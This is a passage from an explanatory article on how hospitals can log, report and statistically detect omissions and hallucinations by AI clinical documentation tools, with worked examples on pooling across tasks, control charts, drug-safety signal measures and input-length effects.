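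Patients know things that a later doctor does not, such as which tablets they take and whether anyone examined them. The Healthwatch England cases include errors that clinicians had already approved. Stanciuc quotes the watchdog as saying that inaccuracies "may persist in their records if the patient doesn't catch them". But patients can correct only what they read and understand, and they may not notice that a leaflet omits a warning they never heard.

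Patients may also report the fewest corrections where errors are most common. Topaz and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and they expect poorer documentation for people with limited English. Patients who struggle to follow the consultation in English will also find it harder to check and dispute the note. A clinic that counts corrections per patient could therefore conclude that its scribe is most accurate for the patients whose notes contain the most errors.

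### What to store with each draft

A report that "the scribe got the drug wrong" is of little use unless investigators can recover the draft and the model's input. The table lists what they need.

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt version and settings | An update to any of them can introduce or remove a failure |
| Task | The same model may write visit notes and discharge instructions |
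| Input length in tokens, and whether the software cut anything | The model cannot report an allergy it never received |
| Source, including the transcript and any record extracts | Without it, nobody can confirm a hallucination or an omission |
| Draft exactly as the model produced it | The signed note may no longer contain the error |
| Edits, signed version and times of opening and signing | They show what the clinician changed and how quickly |
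| Site, and a coded identifier for the clinician | Reports may cluster in one clinic or come from one person |

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for such records. Each call to a model creates one record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software sends the first message when the call starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages add the output and, when available, the clinician's feedback and what happened to the patient. A hospital using MedLog for an AI scribe could record the prompt under inputs and the edits to the note under feedback.

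A shared identifier links the steps of one job. In the demyelination case, an investigator could check the stored transcript for "null" before listening to the recording.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four pilots, none of which involved a documentation tool. Two of the pilots revealed failures that occurred under particular conditions. In a Swiss intensive care unit, a warning system's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the patient's latest laboratory result became older, even among patients who deteriorated within eight hours. In New York, a model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the records, so the overall figures would have hidden the problem.

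In both pilots, the hospital could learn automatically whether a prediction was right from whether the patient deteriorated or attended. When a scribe omits an allergy from a note, no comparable outcome reveals the error. Logging the scribe's work therefore won't find the error, but it preserves the evidence until a clinician, patient or automated checker does.

### The privacy cost of keeping recordings

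A recording contains the patient's voice and details that the note rightly leaves out, such as a remark about a marriage or a relative's illness. Topaz and colleagues warn that patients who agree to a recording for their care may not expect a company to use it to train or sell products. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to ask how long a product keeps the audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs, and on what legal basis.

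MedLog can store references to clinical data instead of the data itself, so the text stays in the patient's record under the usual access controls. But if the scribe deletes the transcript, the reference no longer points to anything. Noori and colleagues also suggest storing detailed records only for a random sample, for risky cases or after major updates. Random sampling alone works badly for rare failures. If ten of 50,000 notes have lost the word "null", a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

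A reasonable compromise would be to keep every source and draft for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and then delete most of them. The hospital would keep the sources and drafts for reported notes and for a random sample of other notes, for comparison. It could keep less sensitive details, such as input length and model version, for all notes. However, if a patient finds an error after a year, it may be too late to trace it.

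### Who receives the reports

In Great Britain, the reporting route depends partly on whether a scribe is legally a medical device. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July by the medicines and devices regulator, bases this on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device. Nor is one that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record or suggests codes for conditions the speakers named. A product is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself.

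Even a scribe that only summarises becomes a medical device if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A plain scribe that hallucinates a diagnosis does not become a device by doing so, because an unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them, and that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and trusts.

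If a scribe is a medical device, its manufacturer must report serious incidents to the MHRA, including those that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. NHS England tells hospitals to report concerns about devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Hospitals should also report safety concerns through their local incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. The local system and the supplier are therefore the main routes in England for reporting errors by a scribe that is not a medical device. NHS England also wants hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

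Responsibility for harm is less settled. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may be liable for claims involving AI products. Topaz and colleagues report that the surgeons' professional college in Australia has called for changes to civil liability law to clarify who is accountable when AI contributes to harm.

In the United States, Topaz and colleagues found in 2025 that most scribes had no specific oversight from the Food and Drug Administration, because companies often classify them as administrative tools. In May 2026, HealthDay quoted Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, as saying that there was no federal safeguard to vet scribe software. In the two US studies above, clinicians' comments went to the vendor or the hospital.

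Proposed federal rules for health-record software, still under consideration in May, would remove two requirements. One encourages developers to test their products on doctors and nurses. An industry representative, however, thinks companies would still have to run the tests but would no longer have to report the results. The other requirement is for "model cards", which let clinicians look up how an AI tool was designed, tested and meant to be used. The government argues that few people used the cards, while the American Hospital Association considers the information critical to patient safety. Model cards alone would not be enough to trace an error because, as Noori and colleagues note, they describe a model before deployment and do not record how people used it afterwards.

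## Combining evidence from several documentation tasks

Hospitals usually receive flags and reports separately for each documentation task. In a given quarter, the teams responsible for the AI scribe, hospital summaries and discharge instructions might each see six flagged omissions, too few for any of them to notice a pattern. If all three tools use the same language model, the 18 omissions may have a common cause, and pooling the evidence, or analysing it together, could reveal it.

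Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals monitor a capability such as summarising as a whole, using evidence from every task that relies on it. They call this capability-based monitoring. Their proposal, *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, was published in npj Digital Medicine in May.

### The case for monitoring by capability

Hospitals already monitor older prediction software, one model at a time. A model that predicts sepsis, for example, is trained for one task on one set of patients, and it becomes less accurate as new patients differ more from that set. A general language model is not trained on a particular hospital's patients, or only to write discharge summaries. Kellogg and colleagues therefore expect its performance to vary with the prompt, the setting and the age of the model's knowledge, rather than inevitably decline in the same way. They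 also expect a weakness in summarising to affect every task that involves summarising.

Combining evidence also helps because most tasks produce too few drafts to reveal a rare failure. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University Health System that searches a patient's record and writes summaries and other text from it. Users had saved 752 prompts for reuse and run them 15,322 times, or about 20 times each on average. If a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 drafts, 20 runs have about a 2% chance of including a case. Scout also received 32,474 requests to summarise or synthesise a record, and the same failure rate would produce about 32 cases among them.

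Kellogg and colleagues list ten capabilities, including summarising, translation, simplification and clinical reasoning. Some tasks need more than one. Writing discharge instructions involves both summarising and simplification, so a missing warning could indicate a weakness in either.

The monitoring has two tiers. Automated checks, including LLM judges, screen drafts frequently and cheaply, and people review the flagged drafts to work out what went wrong. The LLM judges also make errors, so people have to audit them periodically. For smaller hospitals, Kellogg and colleagues suggest a "lite" version with core safety checks, simple sampling and manual review. This version would reveal common problems in summarising but probably miss rare ones.

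Kellogg and colleagues say that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that many automated measures still need validation, and that nobody has settled how often to check or what result should raise an alarm. Monitoring on this scale costs money and creates more sensitive logs. A central team may respond more slowly to the needs of individual departments. Very high-risk uses would still need their own monitoring, and every tool would need an evaluation before deployment.

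A more basic objection is that tasks using the same model may not fail in the same ways. Asgari and colleagues found that a model's errors depend heavily on its prompt and the steps of the process. An error caused by the scribe's prompt may therefore not occur in the tool that writes discharge instructions. The fault can also lie in the surrounding software. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) investigated low ratings for apparent dosing errors and found that the model had never received the medication information the raters expected. Kellogg and colleagues recommend ruling out such causes before treating a failure as shared, and warn that one repair may not work for every task.

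### The imagined hospital

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefits with a hospital that uses a language model for visit notes, hospital-course summaries and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three tasks, but too rarely for any one task to stand out. The pattern becomes statistically significant when the hospital groups the flags. Staff then discover that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and they fix the problem in all three tasks by adding a step that shortens inputs before they reach the model.

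In the same hospital, a rare token appears many times in one patient's inpatient notes and triggers biased language in the draft. Simulations confirm that the other summarising tasks have the same weakness, so the hospital installs a filter for all of them.

Neither event happened. The example begins by asking readers to "envision an institution", and the article analyses no data.

Pooling results from several tasks can show that omissions are more frequent than expected, but someone still has to compare the lengths of the inputs to tell whether length is involved. Shortening the input to fix the problem is also risky, because it could remove an allergy and cause the kind of omission it was meant to prevent.

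Pooling helps even less in the story about the token, because the trigger is in one patient's notes and there are no scattered cases to combine. Somebody has to notice the biased draft and suspect the token before the simulations can begin.

### What Duke and Stanford have found

No hospital appears to have published a real case in which pooling flags across tasks revealed a failure that monitoring each task separately had missed. Duke has come closest by applying the same fix across tasks, but it did not find the fault by pooling flags.

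In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a Scout prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues say that only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the error. The team added an instruction to copy medication information word for word and not calculate doses, first to the prompt under evaluation, then to the saved version, and finally to the general instructions for every Scout request. No affected draft had entered a patient's chart.

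Testing in May revealed another fault. The component that searches the record could fail partway through, which left Scout without evidence when it wrote its answer. Duke moved the check for evidence to just before the final answer, and this fix also applied to every task.

In both cases the team found the fault through evaluation or testing and then repaired it everywhere. Duke logs every run of a saved prompt, which would help with pooling evidence, but Yeh and colleagues did not have a complete series of incident reports. Duke also evaluates each prompt on too few runs to find rare failures. A prompt for 6 to 20 users needs at least 30 evaluated runs, and even 30 flawless runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

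Stanford Medicine monitors its ChatEHR system partly by task and partly in a way that is closer to monitoring by capability. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that ChatEHR runs seven automated tasks. The team builds a separate test set for each task and repeats the tests when a model changes. Clinicians can also type their own requests, which software groups by type so the team can check summaries from many departments together. An automated check of 719 summaries found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) per summary.

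In an earlier pilot, manual review found that most errors in such summaries concerned the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. Grouping the summaries therefore helped identify common kinds of error, but it did not reveal a rare condition that triggered them. The check also detects only unsupported statements, so it could not have found the missing information in the imagined hospital.

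### Eighteen flagged omissions

A small calculation shows what pooling can add. Suppose a hospital sorts the inputs for each task by length and marks the longest 10%. If omissions have nothing to do with length, each flagged omission has a one-in-ten chance of coming from a marked input. Among *n* independent omissions, the chance that *k* or more do so is

P(*k* or more) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

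where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* omissions out of *n*.

Each of the three tasks has 6 flagged omissions, 2 of them from the longest inputs. Chance would produce 2 or more with probability 0.11, so none of the three teams has much reason to investigate. Combined, the tasks have 6 of 18 omissions from the longest inputs, and chance would produce 6 or more with probability 0.006. The share is still one third, but it is now based on three times as many omissions.

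The result depends on the 18 omissions being independent, which they may not be. If the model writes discharge instructions from the hospital summary, an allergy missing from the summary will probably be missing from the instructions too. Suppose all six omissions in the instructions were copied from the summary. The hospital would then have only 12 separate omissions, 4 of them from long inputs, and the probability would rise to 0.026. Reviewers should therefore trace each omission to its origin and count it once.

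How the hospital chose the 10% cut-off also matters. If staff tried ten cut-offs and reported the most striking one, they had ten chances to find a coincidence. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests, which raises it from 0.006 to 0.06, just above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because the cut-offs overlap. The longest 10% of inputs includes all of the longest 5%, so the ten tests are far from independent. A permutation test accounts for this overlap. The computer shuffles the lengths among the drafts within each task, finds the smallest probability across all ten cut-offs, and repeats this thousands of times. The corrected probability is the share of shuffles whose smallest probability is no larger than the one from the real data. The simplest remedy is to choose one cut-off and test it on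 new drafts.

A hospital will rarely suspect length alone. It might also compare telephone visits, interpreted visits, night shifts and particular departments. If it tests 20 unrelated conditions at the 0.05 level and none of them matters, it has a 64% chance of at least one false lead. How strictly to correct for this depends on how much work it takes to follow a lead. If checking one takes an afternoon of reading, the hospital could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false leads among the results it selects and misses fewer real ones than Bonferroni. It should ask for stronger evidence before redesigning three tools.

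### A fault in only one task

Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose only the scribe's software mishandles long inputs. Four of its 6 flagged omissions come from the longest 10% of inputs, and the probability of at least 4 by chance is 0.001. The other two tasks have 6 flagged omissions each, none from long inputs. When the tasks are pooled, the count is 4 of 18, and the probability of at least 4 by chance rises to 0.10. A hospital that looks only at the pooled result would miss a fault that the scribe team could have found on its own.

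One alternative is to test each task separately and then combine the probabilities, or p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

*X* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃).

If length is irrelevant in all three tasks, *X* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, which gives an overall p-value. A hospital can also multiply the smallest of the three p-values by three, to allow for having chosen the most striking task.

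| Analysis | 2 of 6 in every task | 4 of 6 in one task, 0 of 6 in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the counts | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Combine the p-values by Fisher's method | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Smallest p-value, multiplied by three | 0.34 | 0.004 |

Pooling the tasks works best for detecting a weakness they all share, while a fault confined to one task is best detected using the smallest p-value. Fisher's method can detect both but is less sensitive to each than the method suited to it, partly because a task with six omissions can produce only a few different p-values.

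A hospital does not know in advance whether a fault is shared across tasks or local to one. It can run the pooled test and the three separate ones, then multiply every p-value by four to correct for the number of tests. The p-values are then 0.026 for the shared fault and 0.005 for the local one, both still below 0.05. Trying ten length cut-offs as well makes 40 tests, and the p-values rise to 0.26 and 0.05. Trying many cut-offs therefore raises the p-values much more than running both pooled and separate tests does.

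These tests can only suggest whether length matters. A hierarchical model estimates how much it matters in each task. It assumes that the tasks are related but lets each keep its own rate, which it pulls towards the overall rate. In a simplified version, if *x* of a task's *n* omissions come from long inputs and the overall share is *r*, the estimate for that task is

(*x* + *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *m*),

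where *m* sets how strongly the tasks influence each other.

For the local fault, the raw shares are 67% for the scribe and 0% for the other tasks, with an overall share of 22%. If *m* is 6, the estimates become 44% and 11%, so the scribe still stands out. If *m* is 60, they become 26% and 20%, and the difference almost disappears. A full hierarchical model estimates the strength of the influence from the data, but three tasks provide little information about how much tasks differ. The result then depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption, so trying several is worthwhile.

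Researchers developed such models for drug trials, which also record many kinds of rare event. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of trial methods, credits Berry and Berry with the first model of this kind. It assumes that side effects in the same body system tend to resemble each other, so if several heart problems become slightly more common, each increase makes the others more credible. *Two-stage Bayesian hierarchical modeling for blinded and unblinded safety monitoring* builds on the same model to address the problem of multiple tests, which arises when a trial examines many side effects at once.

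The drawback is the same as in the scribe example. According to *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, a signal loses strength when it is the only one in its group. The review also describes how to compensate by giving different kinds of mistake different weights. For example, a hospital could accept more false alarms about missing allergies to overlook fewer real omissions.

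### Tasks that differ in length and in flagging

The hospital in these examples marked the longest 10% of inputs within each task. If it had used a single cut-off for all tasks, say 10,000 tokens, most visit notes would have counted as short and most hospital summaries as long. Comparing short and long inputs would then have largely meant comparing visit notes with hospital summaries.

The figures below are invented. Clinicians flag omissions in visit notes fairly often, while the doctors who receive hospital summaries seldom report any.

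| | Short inputs flagged | Long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Hospital summaries | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 36 of 9,000 (0.4%) |
| Both tasks | 182 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 76 of 10,000 (0.8%) |

Long inputs are flagged twice as often as short ones within each task, but less than half as often when the tasks are pooled. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because most of the long inputs belong to the task whose readers rarely report anything.

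The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test avoids the problem by comparing long and short inputs within each task before it combines the results. One tenth of the visit notes had long inputs, so if length were irrelevant, about 22 of the 220 flags should fall on them. The actual number is 40, an excess of 18. Nine tenths of the hospital summaries had long inputs, so about 34.2 of the 38 flags should fall on those. The actual number is 36, an excess of 1.8. The test adds up the excesses and compares the sum with its variance:

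χ² = (Σ(*a*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ))² / Σ*V*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the actual number of flags on long inputs in task *i*, *E*ᵢ is the expected number and *V*ᵢ its variance. The total excess of 19.8 gives χ² = 17.2 and a p-value of about 0.00003. A related formula, the Mantel–Haenszel risk ratio, correctly estimates that long inputs double the flag rate.

The test adds up excesses, so it loses power when they point in opposite directions. If a scribe fails on long inputs and a summary tool fails on short ones, their excesses could cancel out. The standard version is also unreliable for very small numbers. For the 18 omissions above, it would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.0005, compared with an exact value of 0.006. Statistical software usually offers an exact version.

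Separating the data into groups, which statisticians call stratifying, accounts for readers flagging errors at different rates in different tasks. It does not help if flagging also depends on input length within a task. Suppose long inputs double the true rate of omissions, but readers notice half of the omissions from short inputs and only a quarter of those from long ones. Short and long inputs would then have identical flag rates in every task, which would hide the fault. Only a check that is equally thorough for short and long inputs could reveal it.

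Feedback from real use varies between tasks, and the differences are hard to interpret. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its responses. Ratings were positive 72.6% of the time for summaries of a patient's history and 95.6% of the time for lists of barriers to discharge. The summaries may have been worse, or the users who rated them may have been stricter. The task labels are also uncertain, because software assigned them and clinicians agreed with only 69.5% to 73.5% of them, depending on the labelling scheme. Mislabelled requests tend to make differences between tasks look smaller than they are.

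Reporting habits also change over time. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, describe a hospital assistant that received less feedback in routine use than during its pilot. A new tool may have more flags than one that has been in use for a year simply because its users are still paying attention.

Automated checks are more consistent, but a checker used for every task can produce the same false alarm in all of them. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, an LLM judge gave some summaries low scores for completeness. The team inspected these cases and found that the judge had mainly penalized the summaries for omitting the patient's name after the first sentence. If a hospital had pooled such flags from three tasks, it would have found a strong shared pattern with no clinical importance. Clinicians should confirm the flags, or at least a sample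 from each task, before anyone pools them.

### Checking the totals every week

A hospital that continuously monitors its tools tests the same question repeatedly. If nothing is wrong and it tests each week's drafts separately at the 0.05 level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the accumulated total each week lowers that chance to about one in three, because successive totals share most of their data. A p-value of 0.006 in the fortieth week is therefore weaker evidence than the same value from a single planned analysis.

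Ordinary monthly charts are poor at tracking rare failures. If confirmed serious omissions occur in 1 of 1,000 drafts and a tool writes 500 drafts a month, about 61% of months will have none. The chart will mostly show zero, with an occasional jump to 0.2% that looks alarming but means little because it reflects a single omission.

Counting the drafts between failures is more informative. At the normal rate, the average gap is 1,000 drafts, and there is a 1% chance that the next failure will come within ten drafts. Reviewers who chart these gaps, on what is known as a g-chart, can therefore respond to two failures in quick succession without waiting for the end of the month.

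A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart keeps a running score instead. Let *p*₀ be the normal failure rate and *p*₁ the higher rate the hospital wants to detect. After each draft, the score changes by

- ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) if the draft contains the failure
- ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) if it does not

and it returns to zero whenever it would become negative. If *p*₀ is 1 in 1,000 and *p*₁ is 5 in 1,000, each failure adds 1.61 and each sound draft subtracts 0.004. It takes about 400 sound drafts to cancel one failure. If the hospital raises an alarm at a score of 4, three failures within about 200 drafts are enough. It can choose the threshold by simulating how often the chart would raise a false alarm at the normal rate.

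When several tasks share a chart, the hospital should score each draft against the normal rate for its own task. Otherwise a busy month for hospital summaries, which may have more omissions than visit notes, would look as if the model had got worse. The hospital should also keep a separate chart for each task, because a shared chart, like a pooled count, can hide a fault that affects only one task.

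These charts detect change, so they are useful after a vendor updates a model or someone edits a prompt. They are poor at finding a fault that has existed since the tool was installed, because the normal rate already includes it. If a scribe has always dropped facts from its longest inputs, its chart may stay flat for years, and only comparing long and short inputs would reveal the problem.

### Pooling across hospitals

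Even all the tasks in one hospital may not provide enough cases of the rarest failures. If a failure affects 1 in 5,000 drafts, twenty hospitals that each produce 7,500 drafts a year would together have about 30 cases a year. They would also have many more doctors, so they would be more likely to include the few whose way of speaking triggers the failure.

Kellogg and colleagues propose a "monitoring commons" for this purpose. Hospitals would need to log their use of language models in a common format, but would not have to exchange patient data or models. The researchers suggest extending MedLog, the logging format described earlier, with a label for the capability each task uses.

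Even with more hospitals, someone still has to notice the errors. If physicians noticed and reported errors as rarely as in the earlier example of written comments, the 30 cases would produce about one report a year.

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete reports of this kind. They often do not know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports of its suspected side effects with reports for other drugs. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect by the corresponding share for other drugs. *Towards early detection of adverse drug reactions* calculates this ratio from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

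The same calculation could work for documentation tools. Imagine a national database with 200 reports about scribes that use one model, of which 30 (15%) concern a lost negation, such as a dropped "null". Of 1,000 reports about scribes that use other models, 40 (4%) do. The ratio is 3.75, which is a reason to investigate. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many notes each model wrote. But the ratio depends on what else people report. If users of the first group of scribes sent in 600 more complaints about page layout, lost negations would fall to 3.75% of their reports, and the ratio would drop to 0.94 although the scribes were no safer.

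The Information Component, another common measure, compares how often a drug and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. *Medicines prescribed in pregnancy*, a protocol for a study in England, describes a plan to use it with a range of uncertainty around each result. The choice of measure matters for rare failures because, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, the simplest measures perform poorly when there are few events, and Bayesian methods can do better.

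Borrowing evidence from related events can also speed up detection. In *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), most of them from the drug company GSK, tested a method that lets reports of one side effect strengthen the evidence for others with a similar clinical meaning. In FDA data, the method detected known problems more than five months earlier than the traditional analysis of each side effect alone. It was also more sensitive, at 57.0%, but a method that borrows readily can be expected to raise more false signals too. By analogy, reports of a missing allergy could strengthen the evidence from reports of a missing drug reaction.

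Medicines are easier to track than language models, however, because a tablet sold under one name contains the same active ingredient in every hospital, while a scribe can keep its name when the model behind it changes. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious omissions from 1% to 3%, and two of five equally large hospitals have received it. If nobody knows which two, only the pooled rate of 1.8% is available, and the increase appears to be 0.8 percentage points instead of 2. If the hospitals had recorded the version, they could compare the two rates directly. If the vendor will not disclose the version, a hospital can at least rerun a fixed set of inputs regularly and note when the drafts change.

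The opposite problem occurs when differently named products use the same model. Twenty hospitals with six brands of scribe might appear to have six unrelated problems. Kellogg and colleagues also point out that different models often have similar training data and methods, so they recommend checking related models when a weakness is found in one.

Drug safety researchers share a standard vocabulary for side effects, MedDRA, but hospitals have no equivalent for errors in clinical notes. The Davis pilot and the three-scribe census, for example, defined omissions differently, and Fox and colleagues accepted far more suspected errors when they relaxed their review standard. If one hospital in a shared database used a strict standard and another a lenient one, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in their error rates came from the scribes or the standards.

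Comparisons within each hospital are more robust, because strict and lenient hospitals can each compare their own long and short inputs. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can then combine the results, with hospitals in place of tasks. Each hospital has to apply its standard equally to long and short inputs, and the standards have to cover the same kind of error. If one hospital counts only wrong doses and another only missing allergies, a combined result would have no clear meaning. Repeating the analysis with each hospital left out in turn would show whether the pattern depends on a single site, which may have an unusual prompt or one very diligent reporter.

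## Testing whether failures depend on input length

Pooled omissions can suggest that a tool fails more often on long inputs, but they don't show why. The model may never have received part of the record, or it may have received everything and overlooked a fact. These two causes need different fixes and produce different patterns when a hospital compares errors with input length.

| Cause | Pattern as inputs get longer | Where the errors are |
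|---|---|---|
| Text cut off at the context window | None up to a fixed length, then an abrupt start | Facts from the part that the software cut |
| Facts overlooked in a long input | Gradual rise | Anywhere in the record, often the middle |
| Contradictory or outdated entries | Rise with the number of changes in the record, more than with its length | Drugs, diagnoses and plans that changed during the stay |
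| Record split into parts | Start at the length where splitting begins | Facts whose context is in another part |
| Long draft that drifts from the source | Rise with the length of the draft | Often the end of the draft |

### Text cut off at the context window

A model's context window has to hold the instructions, the record and the draft. For example, an 8,192-token window with 700 tokens of instructions and 1,000 reserved for the draft leaves 6,492 for the record. If the record is longer, the software may report an error or silently drop the excess.

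In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients, such as which breast had the tumour. The models received whole records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Between the shortest and longest quarters of the records, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%, and that of Qwen3-30B from 96.3% to 94.7%. The accuracy of two models specialised in Finnish, both with a context window of 8,192 tokens, fell much further, from 92.6% to 6.2% for the larger model and from 74.5% to 0.9% for the smaller.

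Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out that the quarters contained different patients and questions, but that can hardly explain why scores collapsed only in the two models with short context windows. The prompts listed the possible answers, so even guessing would probably have scored above 0.9%. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers, which a clinician would notice. A tool that cuts the record without warning is more dangerous because it can still write a fluent summary of what remains.

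When software silently truncates records above a length limit, the omission rate jumps at that limit only for facts in the removed text. If the software removes the oldest text first, an allergy recorded on admission is lost from every record above the limit. The overall omission rate rises more gradually, because a record 5% over the limit loses about 5% of its text and a record twice the limit loses half. Reviewers should therefore note where in the record each omitted fact appeared.

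### Facts overlooked in a long input

Models also miss facts in records that fit easily into their context windows. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. The researchers asked each question three times, once with only the relevant evidence, once with all the records from the day of the decision, and once with the full history up to that point. The full histories averaged about 30,800 tokens, and the four commercial models they tested had windows of at least 256,000 tokens.

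| Model | Relevant evidence only | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The models were 10 to 16 percentage points less accurate with the full history than with the evidence alone. The patients and questions were the same in both cases, so the difference cannot be due to sicker patients. The models tested were fast, cheaper ones, and the largest current models may do better.

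However, the easiest version differed in more than length, because someone had already found the evidence. Xiang and colleagues also had software retrieve the passages that seemed relevant to each question. This cut the input for three Qwen3.5 models from about 31,000 tokens to 4,300, but their average accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 59.6% for the full history. The software may have missed some of the evidence, which would cancel out any benefit from a shorter input. When the models could search the record repeatedly, accuracy rose to 64.2%, although they processed slightly more tokens than before. Finding the right evidence therefore seems to be at least part of the problem.

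Omissions caused by the model overlooking facts should rise gradually with input length, rather than jump at a particular length. A fact's position in the input may also matter. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) cites research in which models recovered information from the middle of a long input least reliably.

Some tasks show no rise in errors with longer input. In *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of extracting medical concepts from notes, the correlation between note length and accuracy was 0.02, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07. An equivalence test suggested that any correlation was smaller than 0.1, a margin chosen in advance. This is stronger evidence against a length effect than failing to find a significant one.

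But the correlation for a rare failure can fall within that margin. If a scribe drops "null" in 1 of 100 notes from the longest 2% of inputs and in no others, as in the earlier example, the correlation between length and failure would be just under 0.1 at most. A tester could then conclude from an equivalence test that length has a negligible effect, even though every failure came from a long input.

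### Contradictory and outdated entries

A long hospital stay gives the record more time to change. A doctor might prescribe a blood thinner on day one and stop it on day three, while a note copied forward on day six still lists it. A model that reads all three entries can still report the drug as current. The risk depends mainly on the number of these conflicts, so a short record with ten medication changes may be more dangerous than a long one full of routine nursing observations.

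Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested a related problem by having a model rewrite one passage of a hospital record to add an unconfirmed diagnosis. For comparison, the same model also rewrote the passage without adding the diagnosis. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, then wrote a hospital-course summary from each version of the record. The added diagnosis carried over into 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, and into 16.1% when it was one that seldom does. Those summaries nearly always described it as a possibility.

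A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. These errors did not require a long record, but long records have more room for such entries.

### Records split into parts

Software can avoid long inputs by splitting a record, processing each part separately and joining the results. The model is then less likely to miss a fact, but it may misinterpret one whose context is in another part. For example, if "stopped after a rash" is in one part and the drug's name is in the previous one, the model may fill in the wrong drug.

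Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) measured both effects in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had three small open models rephrase 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The models rephrased the notes both whole and in parts of about 150 words. For two of the models, the researchers then used Gemini 2.5 to break a small sample of notes into individual facts. Recall is the share of the original facts that the new version kept, and precision is the share of facts in the new version that the original supported. The table gives the results for notes of more than 2,000 words.

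| Model and method | Recall | Precision | Facts per rephrased note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole note | 0.31 | 0.90 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, in parts | 0.79 | 0.87 | 297 |
| Mistral 7B, whole note | 0.72 | 0.96 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B, in parts | 0.78 | 0.94 | 251 |

When Llama rephrased notes in parts, the number of unsupported facts rose from about 10 per note to about 39. The fall in precision was small compared with the gain in recall, but each rephrased note had almost three times as many facts. Whether the gain in recall justifies the extra unsupported facts depends on which facts are recovered and which are added. A hospital might accept several vague additions to avoid losing an allergy, but not an invented dose.

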